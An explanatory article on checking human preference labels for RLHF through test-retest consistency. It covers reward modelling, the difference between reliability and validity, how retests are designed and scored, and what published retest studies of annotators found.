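# Test-Retest Consistency as a Check on Human Preference Labels, and the Idiosyncratic Interpretations It Misses

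## Preference labels and what it means for them to be reliable or valid

A preference label is a person's recorded judgment that one response from an AI model is better than another, or a rating of a single response. Companies and researchers collect these labels from people called annotators and use them to train chatbots and to compare one chatbot with another. Both uses depend on the labels being trustworthy. One check, from psychology and survey research, is to show an annotator the same item twice, some days apart, and see whether the two answers match. Retest agreement is how often, or how closely, they match. Psychologists call it test-retest reliability, and language researchers call it intra-annotator agreement. An annotator can pass this check while judging by something other than what the task's designers intended, which is harder to detect than inconsistency.

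### From a choice to a reward

Preference labels enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's requests. They then collect preference labels and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher numbers.

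In an early Anthropic interface, the annotator held a conversation with a model and chose between two possible replies. In some tasks, annotators also rate the strength of their preference, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers usually keep only which response won, so most of this detail is lost before training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting data as a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

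Lambert illustrates differences of style with two replies, one blunt and one warm, to a user who is panicking about a presentation. A similar user might tell a health-information assistant that they are giving a talk tomorrow and that their heart pounds whenever they think about it. Response A reads, "Your body is releasing adrenaline, which speeds up the heart and can make your hands shake. This is a common stress response, and it usually eases a few minutes into the talk." Response B reads, "That sounds miserable, and plenty of good speakers feel the same the night before. Say your opening out loud twice, write the first line on a card, and then go to bed." Three annotators are asked which response is more helpful. Ines chooses A, while Sam and Ada choose B.

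To turn choices like these into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the three labels above are the only data, the best-fitting probability for B is two thirds, which requires a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, in B's favor. A real reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score, so training on this pair will also shift the scores of other responses that resemble A or B. The chatbot trained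 with this reward model then moves a little toward replies like B.

The formula does not record why an annotator chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the score as standing for whatever aspects of a response the annotators happened to be using, and the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that preference labels are not ground truth in the way answers in a mathematical dataset are. People produce them under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

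In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert reports that AI models now generate much of the data for this stage of training, and that academic studies find AI-made preference labels about as good as human ones. The leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. What human labels measure also matters when AI models do the labeling, because developers commonly validate an AI judge by how well it agrees with people.

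### Three assumptions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind this pipeline in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The assumptions are that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the annotation task captures that preference, and that aggregation, such as a majority vote or an average, recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

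Critics have so far focused on aggregation. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to serve people with differing values, argue that disagreement can reflect a real difference of values, in which case a majority vote discards information. Ghafouri and colleagues question the other two assumptions, because they think it makes little sense to debate how to combine preferences before establishing that the answers are preferences. They sort answers into four types, ranging from non-attitudes, given by people with no opinion on the matter, to genuine preferences.

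They expect the assumptions to hold well enough when annotators share an understanding of what they are evaluating, have stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They grant that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially those where one response is clearly better than the other. They are more worried about value-laden material and about abstract words such as "helpful" or "appropriate", which annotators have to interpret for themselves.

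Existing datasets usually hold one answer per annotator per item, so they can rarely show whether a label reflects a settled preference, a guess, or a reaction to the wording of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want several answers from the same person under varied conditions. The simplest way to do this is to ask the identical question again later.

### What a label is supposed to measure

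Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotation is a kind of measurement, and that the people who run it should ask the same questions of it as of any other measurement. A measurement begins with a construct, the quality that someone wants to measure. Constructs often can't be observed directly; nobody can see a response's helpfulness the way they can see its length. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that researchers have to infer such qualities from things they can observe. The designers of an annotation task must therefore decide what they mean by the construct and then build a question around it.

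The criterion is the word or instruction that the annotator has to judge by. In the example, it is the single word "helpful". Suppose the designers of the health assistant take a helpful response to be one that tells the user accurately what is going on. The annotator sees only the question, which does not convey this. Real projects usually give more guidance. Lambert describes the instructions that data buyers and vendors agree on as intricate documents full of corner cases, but he lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions they receive or their own values.

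Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Validity is the degree to which it captures the construct it is meant to measure. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) uses the older language of educational testing, in which validity is whether the test "measures what it purports to measure".

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is perfectly reliable but wrong every time. It shows 75 whenever a person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it, so repeated weighings on that scale will never expose the error. Repetition would quickly expose the problem with a scale that showed the same person 64, then 81, then 70. This is why textbooks call reliability necessary for validity but not sufficient. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, argues that a procedure that gives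 a different result each time cannot be measuring anything about its object. A procedure that gives steady results is measuring something, though possibly the wrong thing.

A bathroom scale that adds five kilograms to every reading still puts people in the right order by weight. Similarly, an annotator who rated every response five points too high would do little harm to a Bradley-Terry reward model, which uses only the differences between scores. Unofficial Google Data Science's blog post *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* describes a more serious error, in which someone uses a bathroom scale to measure height. The readings repeat well, and averaging more of them makes the result steadier, but they still measure weight. Because tall people tend to weigh more, the results may look plausible, but they put people in the wrong order wherever a short person outweighs a tall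 one. In much the same way, an annotator who interprets the criterion in an unintended way will often give the right labels, but will give the wrong ones on exactly the pairs where the intended quality and the one being judged favor different responses.

No single test establishes validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of AI models as judges, describes several components of validity, taken from Jacobs and Wallach. Content validity means that the task covers all the relevant aspects of the construct. Convergent validity means that the results correlate with other measurements of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that they don't vary with a different construct. The health company might check whether its "helpful" labels track separate ratings of accuracy, and whether they track warmth instead. Each of these checks needs information from outside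 the label.

### Three comparisons

A company can check an annotator's label against the same annotator's earlier answer, other annotators' answers, or an expert's answer. Methodologists who study the coding of texts say these comparisons measure stability, reproducibility and accuracy, respectively. In *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence, followed by reproducibility and then stability. However, trusted standards for judging accuracy are rare, and if one exists for every item, the coding is unnecessary, so he settles on agreement between coders.

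Annotation teams in AI research also rely mainly on agreement between annotators to judge quality, according to Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on such teams. Retests are rare by comparison. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported one, and one of the researchers they interviewed doubted that anybody had ever done a retest.

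Annotators can agree and still be wrong, just as ten scales from the same faulty batch can all read 75 for a person who weighs 70. They can share a misreading or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way, and Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat their agreement as evidence of validity. An expert's label comes closest to a test of validity, if the expert knows what the designers meant. But that label is also a human judgment, and on some questions experts disagree or there is no single right answer.

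### Three readings of "helpful"

Ghafouri and colleagues use the word "helpful" to show how differently careful annotators can interpret the same term. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, a third actionable. These readings would explain the choices of Ines, Sam and Ada. Ines wants information, so she prefers response A, which tells the user what is happening in their body and when it is likely to pass, while response B explains nothing. Sam wants emotional support, so he prefers B for its opening, and A reads like a leaflet by comparison. Ada wants something the user can do, so she prefers B, which suggests three things to do tonight while A suggests none.

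Sam and Ada gave the same label for different reasons. If B had offered only sympathy, Ada would have had little reason to choose it. Specialists in psychological testing would say the question lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it does not work the same way for everyone who answers it. None of the three was careless, and each has a real preference, so the first assumption of RLHF holds for all of them. But aggregating their labels gives a bad result, because the majority label is B and the designers, who wanted accurate information, would have chosen A.

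A week later, the company shows the three annotators the same prompt and the same two responses and asks again which is more helpful. Ines chooses A, and Sam and Ada choose B, as they did the first time. An expert who knows the designers' definition of helpfulness picks A, agreeing only with Ines. The retest doesn't distinguish her from the other two, because all three were equally consistent.

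## How a retest of annotators is designed and scored

One repeated pair reveals almost nothing about an annotator's consistency, because someone who tossed a coin both times would give the same answer half the time. A company that wants a usable score needs many repeats from each annotator. It also has to decide which items to repeat, how to keep annotators from noticing the repeats, how long to wait before showing them, and what counts as the same answer.

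### Choosing the repeats and hiding them

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. At the 5% rate, an annotator who labels 100 items will see only five repeats. An annotator must label about 190 items to get 15 repeats even at the 8% rate, so on smaller jobs the company has to repeat a larger share.

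They also recommend drawing the repeats at random, within each type of content if the content varies a lot. If the health company repeated only pairs with one obviously better response, its annotators would look more consistent than they are on the rest of their work. Researchers sometimes choose hard items on purpose. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) retested crowdworkers on 50 items from each of four language tasks, using only items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so its results describe difficult items rather than typical ones.

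The repeated item has to be identical, down to the text of both responses. If the company generated new responses to the same prompt, a changed answer might only reflect the changed text. The annotator also shouldn't be able to see the earlier answer or recognize the item as a test, since people who notice a repeat may try to reproduce their earlier answer instead of judging again. Ghafouri and colleagues want at least 20 other items between the two showings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study in which people rated how similar two AI responses were, used a minimum of 12. It scattered the repeats through the sequence and always began and ended with an ordinary item. It also included a few pairs whose two responses were the same text, which anyone paying attention should rate as nearly identical. These pairs check attention, but a person can pass them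 and still give unstable answers to harder questions.

### How long to wait

Even a well-hidden repeat gives too high a consistency score if the annotator remembers the first answer, because the second answer is then partly a copy of it. In a 1990 Dutch survey study, van Meurs and Saris repeated questions after about nine minutes, then asked people whether they remembered their earlier answer and what it had been. About 70% of those who said they remembered could reproduce it, compared with about 36% of those who said they didn't. The 36% had presumably arrived at the same answer again because their opinion was stable, so van Meurs and Saris attributed the 34-percentage-point difference to memory.

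Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, used the same approach in a web survey, repeating one of the first questions at the end, after about 20 minutes and 127 other questions. They found that 60% of people could reproduce their earlier answer, and estimated that 17% of those did so from memory. People who took longer over the survey remembered no less. A one-minute task of judging whether sentences were grammatical, meant to disrupt memory, didn't reduce recall either.

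These findings come from opinion questions, and memory effects may be weaker or stronger in preference labeling. Van Meurs and Saris found that memory effects disappeared after about 24 minutes when the questions in between were on similar topics, but only after 80 minutes when they were on other topics. An annotator who compares one pair of chatbot replies after another is closer to the first situation. But people were more likely to remember answers at the extremes of the scale, so a retest may overstate consistency most for strong preferences. Twenty intervening items seems a bare minimum on this evidence, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves prefer to put the repeats in a different session where possible.

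Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 language-research papers that reported a retest. Fifteen gave too little information to work out the interval between the two rounds of annotation, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Two of the papers compared different intervals. One used gaps of one week, two weeks and a month on a translation task, and the other used gaps from a few minutes to a few days on rating scales. Both found that consistency fell as the gap grew.

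The point where the decline levels off is less clear. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) retested people on hate speech labels after two to eight weeks and saw no further decline beyond two weeks, though they had usable data from only 22 annotators. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment with health questionnaires in which gaps of two days and two weeks gave about the same reliability. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) point out in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* that most work on whether people recall their answers has looked at questions repeated within one survey. For a full retest, Ghafouri and colleagues settle on one to two weeks, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

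Annotators also drop out during the wait. In *Consistency is Key*, 30 annotators began the first task and 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people chose between chatbot replies to their own past questions, and ten came back for the retest three days later. If the people who return are more conscientious, their score will overstate the consistency of everyone else.

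### Reversing the two responses

Some annotators tend to choose whichever response appears on the left, especially when they are tired or don't much care. An annotator who clicks the left response every time gets a perfect score if the company shows each repeated pair in its original order, but a score of zero if it swaps the two responses and checks whether the annotator chose the same text.

The similarity study swapped the order of the responses on every repeat, and the hate speech retest shuffled the answer options. If every repeat is swapped, a mismatch might come from either the passage of time or the change of position. A company could separate the two effects by swapping a random half of the repeats and comparing the halves. With 20 repeats per annotator, each half has ten, which is too few to tell whether position affects one annotator but enough to tell whether it matters across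 the whole workforce.

### Counting the matches

The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of repeated items that got the same answer both times, but it depends on what counts as the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators could say that a response was slightly or much better, and a repeat counted as a match if they favored the same response again, whatever the strength. The similarity study used a five-point scale and scored repeats both by exact match and by whether the two ratings were within one point. For overall similarity, annotators gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases (67%) and came within one point in all 24 (100%). The looser rule is also easier to meet by chance, since two random ratings on a five-point scale fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

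Cohen's kappa is a score that corrects for luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is normally used to compare two people, but it works equally well for one person's two sessions. Suppose Ines judges 20 repeated pairs, choosing response A ten times in each session, and 16 of her answers match. Her raw agreement is 80%. By chance, she would choose A both times with probability 0.5 × 0.5 and B both times with the same probability, so the expected chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

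As long as the company randomly chooses which response to call A, chance agreement on preference pairs will stay near one half, and kappa just rescales raw agreement. Kappa matters more when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose Ines instead marks 20 responses as harmful or harmless, and calls two of them harmful in each session, but a different two each time. She again has 16 matches and 80% raw agreement. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. The 80% figure doesn't show that she never called the same response harmful twice.

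Kappa can also mislead when one label dominates. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, one of which is hateful. If one annotator finds it and the other marks everything as harmless, they agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, that researchers often report raw agreement alongside a corrected score.

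For ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, exact matches are too strict, because an annotator who rates a response 73 will rarely choose 73 again. One alternative is the correlation between an annotator's first and second ratings, which measures how closely they rise and fall together. James warns that two sets of ratings can correlate perfectly while one sits well above the other. If Sam rates three responses 40, 55 and 70 in March and 60, 75 and 90 in April, the correlation is 1 although every rating has moved by 20 points. The shift doesn't matter if the company only wants to know which response Sam likes best. But if the ratings measure harm and the company counts anything above 50 as harmful, the first response has gone from not harmful to harmful. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports both the correlation and the size of the change in points for 250 texts that two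 annotators rated again.

The other alternative is to count two ratings as a match if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest three ways of setting it:

- **From easy items.** The company repeats items on which any attentive person should be steady, such as responses that are plainly off topic, and measures how much the ratings move anyway. It then sets the tolerance 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average movement. If ratings of easy items move by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the tolerance is between 13.5 and 16 points.
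- **By rule of thumb.** On a 100-point scale, a difference of up to 15 points is consistent, 16 to 30 is marginal, and more than 30 is inconsistent. On a five-point scale, one point is consistent and three or more is not. On a choice between two responses, any change is a mismatch.
- **By consequences.** The company works out how large a difference would alter the training data, for example by reversing which response ranks higher, and sets the tolerance no higher than that.

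A wider tolerance raises the agreement expected by chance. Someone entering random numbers between 0 and 100 would land within 15 points of their earlier answer about 28% of the time, and within 30 points about half the time.

### What twenty repeats can establish

Ines's 16 matches out of 20 give only a rough estimate of how consistent she would be if the company repeated every item. The 95% confidence interval around her 80% runs from roughly 58% to 92%, and the corresponding interval for her kappa of 0.6 runs from about 0.17 to 0.84. The score is good evidence that she isn't guessing, since a person tossing a coin would get 16 or more matches less than 1% of the time, but it can't establish whether she is unusually steady or fairly erratic.

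This uncertainty matters when a company uses the score to exclude people. If it drops anyone with fewer than 14 matches out of 20, it will drop about 9% of annotators whose true rate is 80%, or about 17 out of 200. About a quarter of annotators whose true rate is 60% will pass. The rule works better against people who answer at random, about 94% of whom will fail.

More repeats narrow the interval, but slowly. If 80 of 100 repeats match, it runs from 71% to 87%. A company could therefore treat a low score on 20 repeats as a reason to collect more from that person, or to read some of their work, before dropping them. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest closer review as an alternative to exclusion. Scores pooled over many annotators are much more precise. If five annotators supply 100 repeats each and 80% of the 500 match, the interval is about 76% to 83%, or a little wider if the five differ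 from one another. The similarity study had only three repeats per annotator, enough for a rough pooled figure but far too few to judge any one annotator.

### Changes of mind and close calls

An annotator can score low without being careless, because people sometimes change their answers for good reasons. Suppose the company reminds its annotators between the two sessions that "helpful" means accurate. Sam, who chose the sympathetic reply the first time, now chooses the informative one. His label has improved, but it counts as a mismatch. Annotators can also learn from the work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled social influence techniques, gained experience, and then labeled the same material again. As the study points out, perfect agreement with their earlier labels would have ruled out any gain in competence.

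A longer gap between the two sessions gives annotators more time to forget their answers, so memory inflates the score less, but it also gives them more time to learn or change their views. A company can limit this second effect by not changing its instructions between sessions.

Pairs of nearly equal quality lower the score for everyone. The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability that an annotator prefers response B, and the same idea can describe one person's repeated choices. If Ada would choose B with probability $p$ each time, and the two occasions are independent, the chance that her answers match is

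$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

When she clearly prefers B, so that $p$ is 0.9, she will match 82% of the time. When she only leans toward B, with $p$ at 0.6, she will match 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected with no preference, even though she is equally careful in both cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a similar gap. People chose the same response again in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better.

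An annotator who receives many close pairs will look less reliable than a colleague who receives easy ones. The fairest comparison gives everyone the same repeated items. If that isn't possible, the company can at least give each annotator a similar mix of easy and difficult pairs.

### Varying more than the date

Ghafouri and colleagues treat the retest as one of four checks on an annotator's consistency. Three of them have the same form. Write $r_a(x, c)$ for annotator $a$'s answer to item $x$ under condition $c$, where the condition covers things like the date, the wording of the question and the order of the responses. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

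$$\mathrm{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\mathrm{rep}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\mathrm{rep}}} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x, c_1) = r_a(x, c_2)\big],$$

$$\mathrm{Frame}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\mathrm{frame}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\mathrm{frame}}} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x, c_1) = r_a(x, c_2)\big],$$

$$\mathrm{Order}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\mathrm{order}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\mathrm{order}}} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x, c_1) = r_a(x, c_2)\big].$$

A retest can measure an annotator's consistency over time, across wordings and across order. Each score is the share of items on which the annotator gave the same answer twice. For consistency over time, the company repeats the same question about the same item at a later date. For consistency across wordings, it rephrases the question or the item without changing the substance. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" make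 a valid pair, but asking whether a response is accurate and then whether it is accurate and complete does not, because the second question adds a requirement. For consistency across order, the company swaps the order of the two responses. On a rating scale, two ratings count as the same answer if they differ by no more than a set tolerance.

The fourth check, consistency across related items, asks whether an annotator takes a coherent position on different items that involve the same value:

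$$\mathrm{Cross}_a = \mathrm{Corr}_{x, x' \in X_{\mathrm{dim}}}\big(r_a(x), r_a(x')\big).$$

Here $X_{\mathrm{dim}}$ is the set of items that involve the value in question. If a company computes the correlation over every ordered pair of different items in $X_{\mathrm{dim}}$, the result depends only on the number of items, not on the annotator's answers. The company therefore has to match the items beforehand, for example by pairing prompts that ask for equally dangerous information, and then check whether the annotator rates the two items in each pair alike.

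Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a low score differently on each check. Instability over time suggests that the person has no real opinion, and sensitivity to wording suggests a preference constructed on the spot. Sensitivity to order suggests little attention to the task. Inconsistency across related items might mean either no opinion or a real one that is still unsettled. They suggest combining the four scores into a single reliability score, either by taking a weighted average or by using the lowest. An annotator who scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 on three checks and 0.50 on order has an average above 0.8, but looks unacceptable if the lowest score is used.

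### What each level of effort buys

Few companies will run all of this on every project, so Ghafouri and colleagues describe three tiers of effort.

| Tier | Extra cost | What the company does | What it should detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 5–10% | Repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items | Severe cases of people answering without an opinion; unreliable annotators |
| Targeted | 15–25% | Adds reworded versions of 10–15% of items, and compares answers to related items | Also preferences that depend on wording, and the items that provoke them |
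| Research-grade | 50% or more | Retests 20–30% of items after one to two weeks, shows the same people both wordings, varies the order, compares groups of annotators, and interviews 10–20 of them | Also differing interpretations of the criterion |

In their example of the lightweight tier, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label. Repeating 5% adds 500 labels, or $250 to a $5,000 budget. They warn that low scores at this tier don't show whether a person has no opinion or one that shifts with the context, and that the tier won't identify items on which nobody gives stable answers.

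The cost of the targeted tier is less certain. Their summary puts it at 15 to 25%, but their worked example comes to 7 to 10%, plus two to four hours of skilled work to write alternative wordings for 1,000 pairs. The example costs less because most annotators see only one version of each item, and the company compares answers between annotators who saw different versions. This requires fewer labels, but a difference between versions may then reflect a difference between the two groups of people. Showing both versions to the same person avoids this problem but costs more.

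The research-grade tier roughly doubles the cost of annotation and requires expertise in psychological testing and interviewing. Ghafouri and colleagues reserve it for datasets that many people will use, for high-stakes applications, and for research on annotation itself. They expect only this tier to find an annotator like Ada, which it could do through its interviews and its comparisons between groups.

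## What retests have found, and what a failed retest shows

In most of the few published retests, annotators changed between a fifth and a third of their answers. The studies are small, and few asked annotators to choose between chatbot replies. It is less clear what a changed answer means. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1960s, because survey respondents also give unstable answers.

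### How often annotators change their answers

Abercrombie and colleagues ran the broadest retest, in which 16 crowdworkers relabeled 50 difficult items from each of four language tasks after two weeks. The workers gave the same answer both times in 74.2% of cases. The last column of this table shows what Cohen's kappa would have been if the workers had used every label equally often.

| Task | Number of labels | Same answer | Kappa, if labels were evenly used |
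|---|---|---|---|
| Is this post offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 0.49 |
| Is this text positive, negative or neither? | 3 | 69.2% | 0.54 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 3 | 72.6% | 0.59 |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 0.61 |

Abercrombie and colleagues concluded that workers found it easier to be consistent on the items about offense and reference, but those tasks had only two labels, so workers could more often repeat an answer by luck. After correcting for chance, workers were least consistent on offense. Their consistency also had little relation to which tasks experts consider objective, since they had about as much trouble deciding whether one sentence follows from another as judging sentiment.

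*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has the closest thing to a retest of ordinary preference labels. Its participants chose between chatbot replies to their own questions, and the person who wanted the answer should be the most likely to have a real preference about a reply. Yet when ten of them returned after three days, they favored the same reply in only 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Someone choosing at random among the five options, which included a tie, would have favored the same reply 40% of the time. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 77%.

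People repeated their slight preferences less often than their strong ones (58.6% against 73.9%), so the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones, which made up 291 of the 673 pairs where people had expressed a preference. The evidence for that decision is weak, because the 15-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points, with samples of 29 slight and 46 strong preferences.

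Two other studies from November 2026 had people repeat ratings instead of choices. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated how similar two responses were. They gave exactly the same rating of form in 18 of 24 cases and of meaning in 19 of 24, and their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, one member of a community rated some images again after six months. The weighted kappa, which penalizes large changes more than small ones, was 0.54, and most of the changes were by a single step. After looking at the cases that changed, the researchers concluded that the annotator had become more alert to errors in how the images represented people.

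People's general opinions about AI may be steadier than their judgments of particular responses. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated chatbots two years earlier and showed them the descriptions they had written at the time of how an AI model should behave. About 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences, although 47% also edited it. This is a lenient test, because agreeing with one's own words is easier than writing them again.

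In the same study, participants talked to four chatbots at once, then rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the four. The highest-rated chatbot also ranked first 68.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. So participants gave different favorites in about three cases in ten, even though they answered both questions in one sitting. This isn't a retest, because the questions differ, but it shows that a person's answer can change even when their opinion has had no time to change.

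### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types, according to what lies behind them.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | What they suggest doing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no opinion and answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator puts a preference together on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question, and interpret the answer with caution |
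| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the response, the scale or the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Use it for training |

In their account, a non-attitude carries no information about what the person values, while a constructed preference carries some because it reveals which considerations the person was weighing at that moment. They cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often don't already have a complete ranking of their options and build one when asked. For example, someone might choose A over B when comparing them directly but give B the higher score when rating them separately.

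Which of these two types applies depends largely on the content being rated. When an annotator gives very different scores to a routine greeting, Ghafouri and colleagues call it a non-attitude, because they can't think of any preference the scores might express. When the response declines to take sides on a controversial question, they call the same behavior a constructed preference, because one could reasonably see the response as balanced or evasive.

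### The same response, scored twice

To see how often each type occurs, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset built from conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which they couldn't see.

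Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of scores, at least 15 points apart, that the same person had given to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 of the pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artifacts and one (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

In the researchers' best-known example, a person typed "Hello" and gave the reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, which the researchers interpreted as a constructed preference. They classified scores of 47 and 1 for a response that merely repeated the prompt as an artifact, since the higher score suggests that the person hadn't read it. In their one example of a genuine preference,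 a person gave 63 and 85 to a response that agreed with the person's view that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

These percentages describe only failures, since Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 pairs because their scores disagreed. They don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores, so the result can't show that 57%, or any other share, of PRISM's labels are non-attitudes. The 44 pairs also aren't independent. The three scores for "Hello" make three pairs, all more than 15 points apart, so one person's greeting seems to account for three of the 44, including the largest difference in the set.

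The classification also depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. All 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and the like were classified as non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight involving factual questions and none of the other 18. This pattern follows mostly from a rule that Ghafouri and colleagues set beforehand, though they take it as a sign that their categories capture a real distinction. Under the rule, an unstable answer counts as a non-attitude where no stable preference is plausible, and they considered none plausible for greetings. Someone who scores a greeting 10 and then 100 might equally have been confused about the slider, which would make the scores an artifact.

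Abercrombie and colleagues asked two postdoctoral researchers in language technology to classify the items on which annotators had been inconsistent or had disagreed as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. The two researchers agreed little, with scores ranging from 0.47 on the sentence-comparison task down to 0.02 on the reference task. The categories they settled on after discussion were not significantly related to how stable the workers' labels were. Reading an item seems to be a poor way to find out why people changed their answers to it.

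Another problem is that the PRISM repeats may not be repeats over time. According to Kirk and colleagues, each conversation opened with responses from up to four different models. After that, the participant saw two responses to every message, both from the model they had scored highest. The two were often similar, and short replies could easily be word for word the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues' examples of non-attitudes include a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" that one person scored both 100 and 50. That message only makes sense in the middle of a conversation, and nobody is likely to type it identically in two separate ones, so the scores probably belong to identical replies on the same screen. If so, the person didn't forget or reconsider anything between them. They may have moved one slider and ignored the other, or assumed that two replies needed different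 scores. Four of the nine published examples from PRISM include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which would fit with an untouched slider if the sliders started there.

### The same request, worded differently

The other analysis uses PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings and compared each person's ratings within each pair.

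They judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. If people were rating the underlying request, their two ratings should be close. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of the 281 cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in the remaining 16.7% (47 cases). In the most extreme case, an annotator rated two requests for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, giving the first 100 and the second 0.

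Consistency varied widely among the pairs. The questions in one pair were about which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives and where the bank's chief executive went to college. Hardly anybody considered either question harmful. Both had an average rating of 6.2, and only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. People were much less consistent on the other two pairs, about the reactor and the search for weaknesses in software, which left more room for judgment. On those, 42 of 181 people (23%) gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

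The prompts in each pair may not be equivalent. The average rating was 79.6 for the first reactor prompt and 64.7 for the second, so the group as a whole considered the second less harmful. If each annotator had judged by whatever word caught their eye, some ratings would have risen and others fallen, and the averages could have stayed close. The first prompt asks how to increase the reaction rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the difference as one of technical vocabulary, but a reader could take the second for an engineer's question about output. In the software pair, only the first prompt says that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, but the averages were nearly equal, so the variation looks more like individual noise.

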